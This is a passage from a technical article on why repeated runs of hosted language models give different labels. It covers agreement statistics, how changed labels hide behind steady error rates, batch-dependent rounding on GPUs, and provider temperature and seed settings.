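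Their result depends partly on the data. The judges chose between two labels, and the researchers had balanced the datasets so that both were about equally common. Kappa is then roughly twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so it ranks the models in the same order as agreement does. If 95.54% is pairwise agreement, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.91 with balanced labels, but only 0.53 if one label covers 5% of the items. Only four of the 12 models, all versions of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, were proprietary and available solely through an API.

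Pairwise percent agreement should be the main figure for repeated runs because it directly measures how many labels stay the same. Reports should also give the share of items that get each label and a separate agreement figure for any rare label that matters. Kappa or alpha is still useful for comparison with human coding studies, which often report one of them.

In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) apply the method of such studies, treating each run as a human coder. They ran one prompt 30 times on up to 500 items for each of twelve labelling tasks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 0.1. After every run they calculated alpha for all the runs so far, and separately for the latest two. Alpha depends on pairs of labels, so it levels off as runs are added, whereas all-run agreement keeps falling.

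Alpha settled quickly at a high value on most of the tasks. The least stable task was guessing how a person had voted from a profile that left out party and ideology. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a rough guide to strong agreement, but when some labels are rare, alpha can be below 0.8 even if very few labels change.

### Answers without a readable label

Suppose five runs on one item return "positive" twice and an unreadable answer three times, which gives ten pairs of runs. If an unreadable answer never counts as a match, even with another unreadable answer, one pair matches and agreement is 10%. If "unreadable" counts as a label, four pairs match and agreement is 40%. If unreadable answers are left out, the one remaining pair matches and agreement is 100%.

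Megahed and colleagues calculated agreement both with and without a penalty for invalid answers, such as "neutral" when the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". The percentages above include the penalty. For 0.9% of the articles (about 12), Claude 3.5 Haiku returned no valid label in any of its five runs. The penalty gives these articles zero agreement even if the model wrote "neutral" every time, so the penalised percentages reflect both how consistent a model was and how often it gave a valid label.

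Leaving out invalid answers can make a model look steadier than it is, because models may fail to give a valid label most often on difficult items, where valid labels would also vary most. The same can happen with Krippendorff's alpha, which skips missing labels. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Fleiss' kappa is unsuitable when labels are missing.

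Suzuki's rule, which counts an answer that the program cannot read as different from every other run, is a sensible default. A study should also report agreement without the unreadable answers, because the difference can show whether to fix the format or the labels. When Barrie and colleagues removed malformed answers, alpha rose sharply for survey replies about the most important issue facing the country, so the format had been the main problem. Alpha hardly changed for the voter profiles, where the labels themselves were unstable.

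### An interval from resampled items

Agreement measured on a sample of items is an estimate, and a bootstrap can show how uncertain it is. The bootstrap draws *n* items at random, with replacement, from the *n* in the table, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the labels for each drawn item together and recalculates the agreement. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

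For the ten items and three runs at the start of this section, the interval for pairwise agreement is 66.7% to 100%, which is too wide to be very useful. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, it would be about 85.0% to 88.3%.

The program must draw whole items because labels of the same item are related. The bootstrap that Barrie and colleagues describe instead draws individual labels, from as many as 15,000 per task. This treats labels of the same item as if they came from separate items, which can make the interval much too narrow as a guide to new texts. Drawing individual labels can also distort the agreement itself. Unless the software removes duplicates, a label drawn twice is counted as two runs that agree. With only two runs, about half the pairs within an item would be a label and its own copy, which would cut the measured disagreement by about half.

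Suzuki resampled whole requests 2,000 times. For GPT-6 Luna through Azure, this gave an interval of 8.6% to 19.7% for the 13.7% disagreement rate. Even this interval may be slightly too narrow, because the calculation treated the 70 requests as independent, although they came from only 49 combinations of a device and a requirement. Resampling the 49 combinations, each with all its requests, would account for requests that share a combination.

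When no label changes, a bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, because every resample shows perfect agreement. An exact calculation still gives an upper limit. If none of 70 independent items changes, the share of items that would change in the same number of runs is below 4.2% with 95% confidence, because 0.958 to the power of 70 is about 0.05.

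## Why a steady error rate can hide changed labels

An error rate shows what share of labels are wrong, but not which ones. When a model labels the same items twice, some items may go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The number of errors changes by the difference between these two counts, but the number of changed labels is at least their sum.

Suppose two runs over 1,000 items make 120 errors each, and 80 items get the same wrong label both times:

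| Run 1 | Run 2 | Items | Effect on the number of errors | Changed labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 840 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 40 | +40 | 40 |
| wrong | right | 40 | −40 | 40 |
| wrong | same wrong label | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 0 | 80 |

The error rate is 12% in both runs, yet 8% of the labels have changed.

With three or more labels, a model can also get an item wrong in both runs but give it a different wrong label each time. For example, it might call an angry customer comment "neutral" in one run and "positive" in the next. This changes the label without changing the error rate. If this happened with all 80 items that were wrong in both runs, 160 labels would change instead of 80.

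Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, 2024) compared language models with compressed versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Accuracy differed by at most about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On multiple-choice tests, counting changes from one wrong answer to another raised the total number of changes by 20% to 40%.

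### The limits that two error rates set

Call the error rates of two runs *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their disagreement rate *D*. Let *a* be the share of items that go from right to wrong and *b* the share that go from wrong to right. Of the items that are wrong in both runs, *c* is the share with different wrong labels and *s* the share with the same one. Then:

*e*₁ = *b* + *c* + *s*

*e*₂ = *a* + *c* + *s*

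*D* = *a* + *b* + *c*

The error rates differ by *a* − *b*, which can never be larger than *D* in either direction. They add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c* + 2*s*, which can never be smaller than *D*. Therefore:

|*e*₁ − *e*₂| ≤ *D* ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂

If two runs each make 120 errors in 1,000 items, *D* is zero when they make the same errors with the same wrong labels. When they share no errors, *D* reaches its upper limit of 24%. Runs 1 and 2 in the table of eight abstracts also shared no errors, so their *D* is 50%, twice the error rate.

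A low enough error rate guarantees high agreement. If two runs each have an error rate of 1%, they must agree on at least 98% of the items, whichever items they get wrong. If each has an error rate of 12%, the guaranteed minimum drops to 76%. At an error rate of 30%, it is only 40%, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

The upper limit also implies that the average error rate of two runs is at least *D*/2, which gives a minimum error rate even for items that nobody has labelled. Suzuki found that two runs of GPT-6 Luna differed on 13.7% of requests, so if every request had one right answer, the average error rate was at least 6.9%. It could have been much higher, because *D* does not count requests where both runs gave the same wrong answer.

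### Why the changes usually cancel

The limits allow a wide range, but by chance the changes usually come close to cancelling out. If the system is the same in both runs, the runs are interchangeable, so a change from right to wrong is as likely as a change from wrong to right. With 80 such changes, the numbers in each direction typically differ by about √80, or nine, just as heads and tails would in 80 coin tosses. The error rate therefore typically moves by about 0.9 points while 8% of the labels change.

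The same reasoning gives a formula for two labels. If the model mislabels item *i* with probability *pᵢ*, two independent runs disagree on it when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, derived this for pairs of classifiers trained on different data, and pointed out that it is twice the variance of the error on that item. Averaged over all items, *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) is therefore *D*/2. Putting this into the earlier variance formula, which also requires errors on different items to be independent, gives:

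variance of a run's error rate = *D*/(2*n*)

For *D* = 8% and 1,000 items, the variance of the error rate is 0.00004 and the standard deviation is 0.63 points, so the expected range over five runs is 1.5 points. The earlier five-run example had the same range, and its standard deviation of 0.56 points corresponds to a *D* of 6.3%. Five error rates within 1.5 points of each other are therefore what we would expect if 60 to 80 labels in every 1,000 changed between any two runs. With more than two possible labels, the number could be higher, because changes from one wrong label to another increase *D* but not the variance.

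More items make the error rate steadier, as these figures for *D* = 8% show:

| Items | Labels expected to change between two runs | Standard deviation of the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.63 points |
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.20 points |
| 100,000 | 8,000 | 0.06 points |

A larger set contains more label changes in each direction, and after these cancel, the remaining difference is a smaller share of the set. The extra items do not change the model's probabilities for any single item, so an abstract with a 50% chance of being excluded still has that chance in a set of 100,000.

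Most label changes occur in close calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a hosted model called Jev judged whether answers met given criteria, in five passes on one day. On one set of answers, 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once, while the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.36 points. For every changed verdict, Jev's average probability that the answer met the criterion was between 40% and 60%.

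### When errors are not independent

The formula fails when errors on different items tend to occur together, or when one error replaces another. Madani and colleagues showed that, for a given *D*, the variance of the overall error rate can then be anything from zero to *D*/2. At *D* = 8%, the standard deviation can be anything from zero to 20 percentage points.

When one error replaces another, the error rate stays steadier than the labels. Suppose a prompt tells the model to keep only one of two reports of the same trial, but the reference labels keep both. The model then always gets one of the two reports wrong, but which one may change from run to run. When it changes, the pair adds to *D* but not to the variance of the error rate.

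Errors that occur together, by contrast, make the error rate vary more between runs. A model that labels a hundred items in one conversation may apply a strict standard to the whole batch in one run and a lenient one in the next. If 80 changed labels in 1,000 all go from right to wrong, the error rate rises by the full eight points. The 20-point extreme would require a system that mislabels every item in about one run out of 24 and none in the others.

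### The same score from different items

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) give a clear example from a real review in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. The review covered research on what people's gaze communicates to others and had 1,131 titles and abstracts to screen. On 17 March 2026, the researchers gave these records to ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking through its web page, in files of about 100, each in a separate conversation. They repeated the procedure the next day with the same prompt, files and record order. The model could include a record, exclude it or mark it unclear, and the researchers counted unclear records as kept.

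The lead reviewer read 859 of the studies in full and judged 316 eligible. Of these 859, the first run kept 202 ineligible studies and missed 55 eligible ones, an error rate of 29.9%. The second kept 208 and missed 54, an error rate of 30.5%. The runs kept 261 and 262 of the eligible studies, respectively. These totals don't show whether the two runs gave each study the same label, but a team that looked only at them would reasonably conclude that the second run had repeated the first.

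Across all 1,131 records, however, the runs agreed on 91.7% and differed on 94. The first run alone kept 39 records and the second alone kept 55. Only the first run kept 14 of the eligible studies and only the second kept another 15, so the selection of these 29 studies depended on which run the team used. It is partly luck that the runs' totals of eligible studies differed by only one, since the numbers of heads and tails in 29 coin tosses typically differ by about five.

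The human screening in the same review came much closer to the upper limit on disagreement. The lead reviewer screened every record, and so did a team of four psychology students who divided the records among themselves:

| Screenings compared | Eligible studies each missed | Missed by both | Kept by only one | *D* among eligible studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two GPT-5.4 runs | 55 and 54 | 40 | 29 | 9.2% |
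| Lead reviewer and student team | 54 and 56 | 6 | 98 | 31.0% |

All four screenings missed about 17% of the eligible studies, so *D* between two of them could be as high as about 35%. The people mostly missed different studies, and together they found 310 of the 316. The two GPT-5.4 runs mostly missed the same studies as each other, and together they found 276. Both runs missed 40 studies, more than the 29 on which they disagreed, and comparing the runs would not have revealed those 40.

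One person judged eligibility, and only for records kept by at least one of four earlier screenings, which included the first GPT-5.4 run and both human screenings. Eligible studies that all four missed are absent from the 316, so the true number of shared misses is probably higher. OpenAI could also have changed the system overnight without announcing it, in which case some of the 94 differences would be drift.

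*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on short web-page tasks, such as filtering a table or moving a slider, and a program checks whether the page ends in the right state. The researchers ran four models twice on 278 tasks, in two modes, with the same software and the same route to each model. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, passed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs. That works out to 24 tasks that went from pass to fail and 24 that went from fail to pass, so the changes cancelled exactly. If each change were a coin toss, an exact tie would have a probability of about 11%.

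Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a pass rate of 77.0% in both of its screenshot runs, even though 19 results changed from pass to fail and 19 from fail to pass. Only one other of the eight combinations of model and mode had an unchanged pass rate, and these two had the lowest agreement between runs, at 82.7% and 86.3%.

Across all eight, pass rates moved by at most 1.4 points, while between 2.5% and 17.3% of the outcomes changed. The 2.5% came from Gemini 3 Flash in the mode that gave agents more information about the page. It failed about 5% of the tasks in each run, so its runs could not have disagreed on more than about 10%. Given GPT-5 mini's failure rate when working from screenshots, its runs could have disagreed on up to 95%. An agent may take up to 20 steps on a task, and one different click can alter everything after it, so outcomes may change more often here than when a model returns a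 single label.

### Prediction churn

Software engineers met the same problem when they replaced one trained classifier with another. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) calls the share of items on which two classifiers differ "churn". In its example, one classifier is right on 90% of items and its replacement on 91%. If the replacement corrects a tenth of the old classifier's errors and changes nothing else, churn is 1%, the lower limit (10% minus 9%). If the two share no errors, churn is 19%, the upper limit (10% plus 9%).

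Unnecessary churn disorients users and disrupts other programs that rely on the labels. It also makes an improvement harder to prove. In the best case, every changed item is a gain, and checking ten by hand is enough to show that the new classifier is better. In the worst case, there are ten gains for every nine losses, and Cormier and colleagues calculate that almost 1,000 changed items would need checking. Engineers can find enough changed items by running both classifiers on as much unlabelled data as they like, and they need to check only the items whose labels differ.

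Repeated runs are closer to the experiments in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), in which Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trained the same image classifier ten times on the same data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 76% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but pairs of classifiers disagreed on an average of 15.2% of the images. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, accuracy was about 94% with the same standard deviation, and average disagreement was 5.7%.

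The ImageNet figures fit the variance formula well. With many categories, *D*/(2*n*) is an upper limit on the variance when errors are independent, so the standard deviation for the 50,000 images of the usual ImageNet test is at most 0.12 points. Disagreement was much more common on images that a classifier got wrong (44.8%) than on those it got right (5.9%). Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, and concluded that it has to be measured separately because it cannot be inferred from accuracy. Their classifiers differed because each training run started from random values and used the data in a random order. A hosted snapshot has fixed weights, so its labels must vary for other reasons, but the same arithmetic applies.

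Labels can also change between versions of a language model. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran each of 900 test items 50 times on each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points. The newer model was reliably better on 11.3% of the items and reliably worse on 8.3%. The study made nine comparisons, each between two models on one test, and found both gains and losses in all of them.

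Ordinary run-to-run variation cannot explain those changes. Xu and Wu counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change passed a statistical test. When they randomly shuffled the two models' answers 1,000 times and repeated the procedure, they never found a reliable change. A small change in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording questions typically moved accuracy by no more than five points but changed many more individual answers.

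Gains and losses can also nearly balance between two different models, which the coin-toss argument does not explain, since one model could be better. For compressed models, Dutta and colleagues found that a slight disturbance overturned wrong answers more easily than right ones, because wrong answers usually had a smaller lead over the second choice. In one compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. A wrong answer to a four-option question that changes at random has a one in three chance of becoming right, and the actual chance was usually somewhat better. Many of the wrong answers that changed moved to another wrong option, but the higher rate of change among wrong answers made up for this.

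### Identical labels that are wrong

Two runs can agree perfectly at any error rate, because *D* is zero whenever they make exactly the same errors. In an extreme case, the study *When Stability Fails* asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to pick 20 genes close to the threshold for significance from a table of gene statistics. It ran each model ten times and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of genes in both divided by the number in at least one, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no gene in common.

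All three models scored 1.00 when the study compared each model's runs with one another. Against the DESeq2 reference list, Gemini 3 again scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00. A score of 0.14 means that two lists of 20 genes share five. Repeating the runs could not have shown which model's list was correct.

In another task, Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. A simple program could have caught that error without reference labels by checking each name against the input. The results come from a single set of gene data and a task with an exact rule, which ordinary software performs perfectly, so they are weak evidence of how often models are consistently wrong on matters of judgement.

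### Individual decisions and totals

Changed labels matter most when a decision depends on each label. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, give the example of a lender that updates its risk model and then refuses applicants whom the old model would have approved. The new model may be more accurate on average, but that does not help an applicant whom it wrongly refuses. Nor does better average accuracy help a patient who gets the wrong treatment because of a risk score, or restore a trial wrongly dropped from a systematic review.

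People who only need a total can often ignore the changes. A company that wants to know what share of 100,000 customer comments are complaints does not need to know which comments the model counted. With two labels and independent errors, the variance of the change in that share between runs is also *D*/(2*n*). If 8,000 labels changed between two runs, the share would typically move by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share is less stable in smaller groups. If the company broke the results down by region, with 100 comments per region and the same rate of label changes, the standard deviation for each region would be 2.0 points.

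A steady total can still be wrong. In Figalová and colleagues' two screening runs, the model kept 463 and 470 of the 859 fully checked records. These totals are close to each other, but both are nearly 50% above the true number of eligible studies, 316. Part of the excess was deliberate, because the prompt told the model not to exclude a record when the abstract left doubt. Correcting such a total requires reference labels for at least a sample of the items, since further runs would only repeat the overestimate.

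*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model judges the replies of others. Switching to a Gemini judge barely moved the overall score, so it made almost no difference to the ranking of the two systems under test. But the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 19.0 percentage points higher than when the evaluation was repeated with nothing changed. For anyone who uses the verdicts on single prompts, the study recommends reporting both the change in the score and the share of changed outcomes, with the same two figures for an unchanged repeat.

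## Why identical requests get different labels

Two identical requests sent a second apart may run on different hardware and software. A large provider runs the same model on many machines, and a routing service such as OpenRouter passes each request to one of several companies that host the model.

### One model, many hosts

Routing services matter most for open-weight models, which any company can download and host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) treats each hosted copy as a separate service that changes over time and may run a different variant of the model. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times on the same mathematics competition at each of several hosts. The scores differed surprisingly between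 hosts.

Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested the usual advice for getting reproducible labels, which is to choose an open-weight model and set the temperature to 0. They had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, through OpenRouter, which spread the requests across 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences received the same label all 100 times.

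Keeping the same label through 100 runs is a strict requirement. If there were two labels and every sentence had a 98.7% chance of getting its usual one in each run, any two runs would agree on about 97% of the sentences. Only about 27% of the sentences would keep the same label through all 100 runs.

For five of the eight models, most of the variance in labels was among requests answered by the same host, so sending every request to one host would not remove it. The same task was reproducible at temperature 0 on the researchers' own hardware, so the variation must come from the way hosts run the models.

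Researchers may not notice how widely a routing service spreads their requests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, OpenRouter's default routing sent one set of requests for a DeepSeek model to 11 hosts. Eight days later, it sent another set to a different mix of hosts.

The text that reaches the model can also change. Software wraps each request in a chat template, which adds markers and sometimes extra instructions. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 normally inserts the date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that a change of date could look like a hardware effect. When their runs spanned two days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different output on different machines but would have given the same output with a fixed date.

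### Sums that depend on their order

The same model can get different arithmetic results from the same text. Computers round after almost every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the next number it can store above 1 is about 1.0078.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in the 16-bit format BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

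Longer sums can have many possible totals, depending on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a test that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different results.

Rounding would not make results vary between runs if the machine always added numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that parallel processing is an incomplete explanation, though a common one, for changes in that order. A graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of a sum at once and can combine them in whatever order they finish, but the small GPU programs that do this arithmetic, called kernels, almost never depend on finishing order when a language model writes text. When a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical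 to the last bit.

### Other customers' requests

The order of addition changes mainly because providers process requests in batches. In a large batch, each GPU core can compute one request's whole sum. In a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding.

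A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which other requests the machine computes with it. Most kernels in common use for matrix multiplication lack this property. Thinking Machines Lab computed a row of a matrix product alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. Some entries in the row differed by as much as 1,669 between the two runs, where each entry was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each.

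Batch sizes depend on how many requests customers are sending at that moment. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the other requests affect only the order in which the machine adds a request's own numbers. Their content does not matter, so an abstract about heart drugs does not get a different label just because someone else's request mentions heart drugs.

Different types of GPU can also add the same numbers in different orders. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, using Nvidia's own kernels in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the seven gave identical results on all three GPUs. The differences were at most five millionths of the size of the output, far smaller than typical rounding errors in BF16.

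The effect may be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. According to tianpan.co's *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different subnetwork, which may change everything that follows.

### Random draws and near ties

At a positive temperature, the software draws each token at random. If a model must answer with a single word and gives "keep" a probability of 90% and "exclude" 10%, two runs will disagree 18% of the time even if the arithmetic is identical. A rounding difference that moved the 90% to 90.1% would barely change that rate.

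A seed makes the software use the same random numbers each time, but small differences in the probabilities can still change the label. Suppose the software writes "keep" when the random number is below the probability of "keep" and "exclude" otherwise, and the seed always produces 0.73. If that probability is 0.731 in one run and 0.729 in the next, the software writes "keep" in the first run and "exclude" in the second.

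At temperature 0, the model picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, so a rounding difference matters only if it changes which token scores highest. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case where this happened. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run with the same preceding text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have".

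### One changed token

A single different token can change the rest of a reply. Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 replies to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. At the 103rd, partway through Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

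Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They processed 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches, with replies of 512 tokens. Replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but once they differed, they differed again almost immediately.

Most of these differences don't affect a label. Queens is in New York City, so anyone extracting Feynman's birthplace at city level would get the same answer from all 1,000 replies.

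Two runs of the same request are more likely to differ when the model reasons at length before giving a label. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing between runs, a one-token label would change 0.1% of the time, but a 1,000-token chain of reasoning would contain at least one change 63% of the time. An early change might lead the model to check a different exclusion criterion first or read an ambiguous sentence differently, and so reach a different label.

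Yuan and colleagues tested how far this affects final answers. They ran four open models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two tests were in mathematics: AIME'24, with 30 problems, and MATH500, with 500. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points:

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
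| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the abstract is a standard deviation of 9.15 points, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three of the 30 problems. This is also about the most that independent errors could produce, since the share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.13 points. An estimate from 12 setups is rough, and the true figure may well be lower.

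The MATH500 figures are more reliable and much smaller, but they don't show how many individual answers changed. If errors on different problems are independent, a standard deviation of 1.04 points on 500 problems means that about 11% of the problems changed between right and wrong from one setup to another. The text of over 90% of the same model's MATH500 replies diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

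The experiment changed hardware and batch size on purpose, so it shows what effects such changes can have, but not how often they occur on a particular hosted model. All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Labels that were close to changing anyway

Rounding changes many probabilities slightly, but a label changes only if the shift is large enough for another label to be chosen. The study of rubric judges shows this clearly because one of its judges, Jev, returns probabilities and writes no text, so it has no random draw of tokens and no chain of reasoning in which a small difference could grow.

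The few verdicts that changed across Jev's five passes were all close calls, with average probabilities between 40% and 60%, but the probabilities shifted on many other items too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, only 4% to 36% of 819 judgements of chemistry answers had exactly the same probability in all five passes, depending on how the researchers asked the question. The reported model version was the same for every request, so a version change does not explain the differences.

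*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent the questions for 50 items twice to five such models through OpenRouter and found similar stability. Four models gave the same decision every time, and the fifth did so 96% of the time. One of the five, a version of Perplexity's Decider, also returned the same probabilities both times. The other four models' probabilities shifted by an average of 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points, and the largest single shift was 11.1 points. A drop of that size would turn a 55% "yes" into a "no" but would not change the decision on a 90% "yes".

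Language models that write text can vary more. In the rubric study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged 82 items twice at a temperature of 1, the only value it allowed, and gave the same verdict on 71 of them (86.6%). Random draws probably account for part of the gap between Luna and Jev. Disagreement was also more likely for Luna because most of its items had three to five possible levels, while Jev's had two.

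### Temperature and seed settings on current models

Most of the deployments that Suzuki tried reject or ignore a temperature of 0, and the rules differ between providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, users should omit temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, which restrict sampling to the more probable tokens. Some values of these settings return an error. A developer who requested a temperature of 0.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini got an error message that only the default of 1 was supported, and quoted it in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

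Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept a request with a temperature but ignore the value, according to vincentschmalbach.com, a developer's blog that cites Google's migration guide. EvoLink, which sells access to models, quotes a passage in which Google warns that future generations will return an error instead. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also lists the three settings as ignored. Without an error to alert them, researchers using these models could report a temperature of 0 in good faith when it had no effect.

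Google had already discouraged low temperatures on models that still used the setting. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results. Yet *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, Google Cloud's Japanese page on generation settings, includes a sample request for Gemini 3.5 Flash with a temperature of 0 and a seed of 5. Users therefore need to check the documentation for the exact model and route.

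Where a provider accepts a seed, setting one can reduce variation but does not guarantee the same label. OpenAI's API has returned a "system fingerprint" that identifies the provider's setup. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by tianpan.co, outputs "will mostly be identical" if the fingerprint, seed and settings all match. Anthropic's guide does not list a seed among its sampling settings.

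### The cost of identical replies

Providers could remove much of the remaining variation by using batch-invariant kernels, which always add a request's numbers in the same order. This makes the model slower, because the kernels can't adapt to the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The standard version took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with an improved kernel took 42.

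vLLM and another such program, SGLang, have since added batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version, which builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work. Gond and colleagues found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the normal mode. The cost can also fall on customers who did not ask for identical replies. With 11 requests in a batch, the normal mode produced 931 tokens per second, but when one of the 11 needed a repeatable reply, the whole batch slowed to 415.

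Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens in the usual fast way, then checks them by recomputing a short stretch of the reply in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always follow the same order. If the tokens match, the server sends them to the user. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards the rest of the stretch and continues from there. The server checks only the requests that need a repeatable reply, so the same batch of 11 ran at 911 tokens per second. Even when every request needed one, the server had to recompute at most 11% of the tokens. The tests used one 8-billion-parameter model, so the slowdown on a much larger hosted model is uncertain.

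LLM-42 and Thinking Machines Lab's kernels give repeatable results only on the same type of GPU, so a provider that moved requests between GPU types could still return different labels. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that keep the order of addition the same across GPU types. With these kernels, the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation gave identical results on the A100, L40S and H100. Other parts of the model, such as the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another, still used ordinary code.

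Running everything in FP32 is simpler but roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32 bits. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged between setups. Cooper and colleagues' kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

Users can use these methods only if the provider installs them. Unless they can switch batch invariance on and off, as Suzuki did, they also cannot tell how much of the variation in a set of labels comes from batching.

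Repeatable replies also have a drawback for a review team. If the model were almost evenly split on an abstract, it would still give the same label in every run, so the team could no longer find that abstract by looking for disagreement between runs.

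## How often labels change within a day

In 2024, Atil and colleagues were among the first to systematically measure how much hosted models vary between runs. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. The tests had 100 to 282 questions each, with two to ten options per question. They ran every model on every test ten times with a few solved examples in the prompt and ten times without them.

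On some tests, the accuracy of the best and worst runs differed by as much as 15 percentage points. The abstract also reports a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance, which is not a difference between two runs. The abstract of the published version, *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), also includes the 70% figure.

### Best and worst possible accuracy

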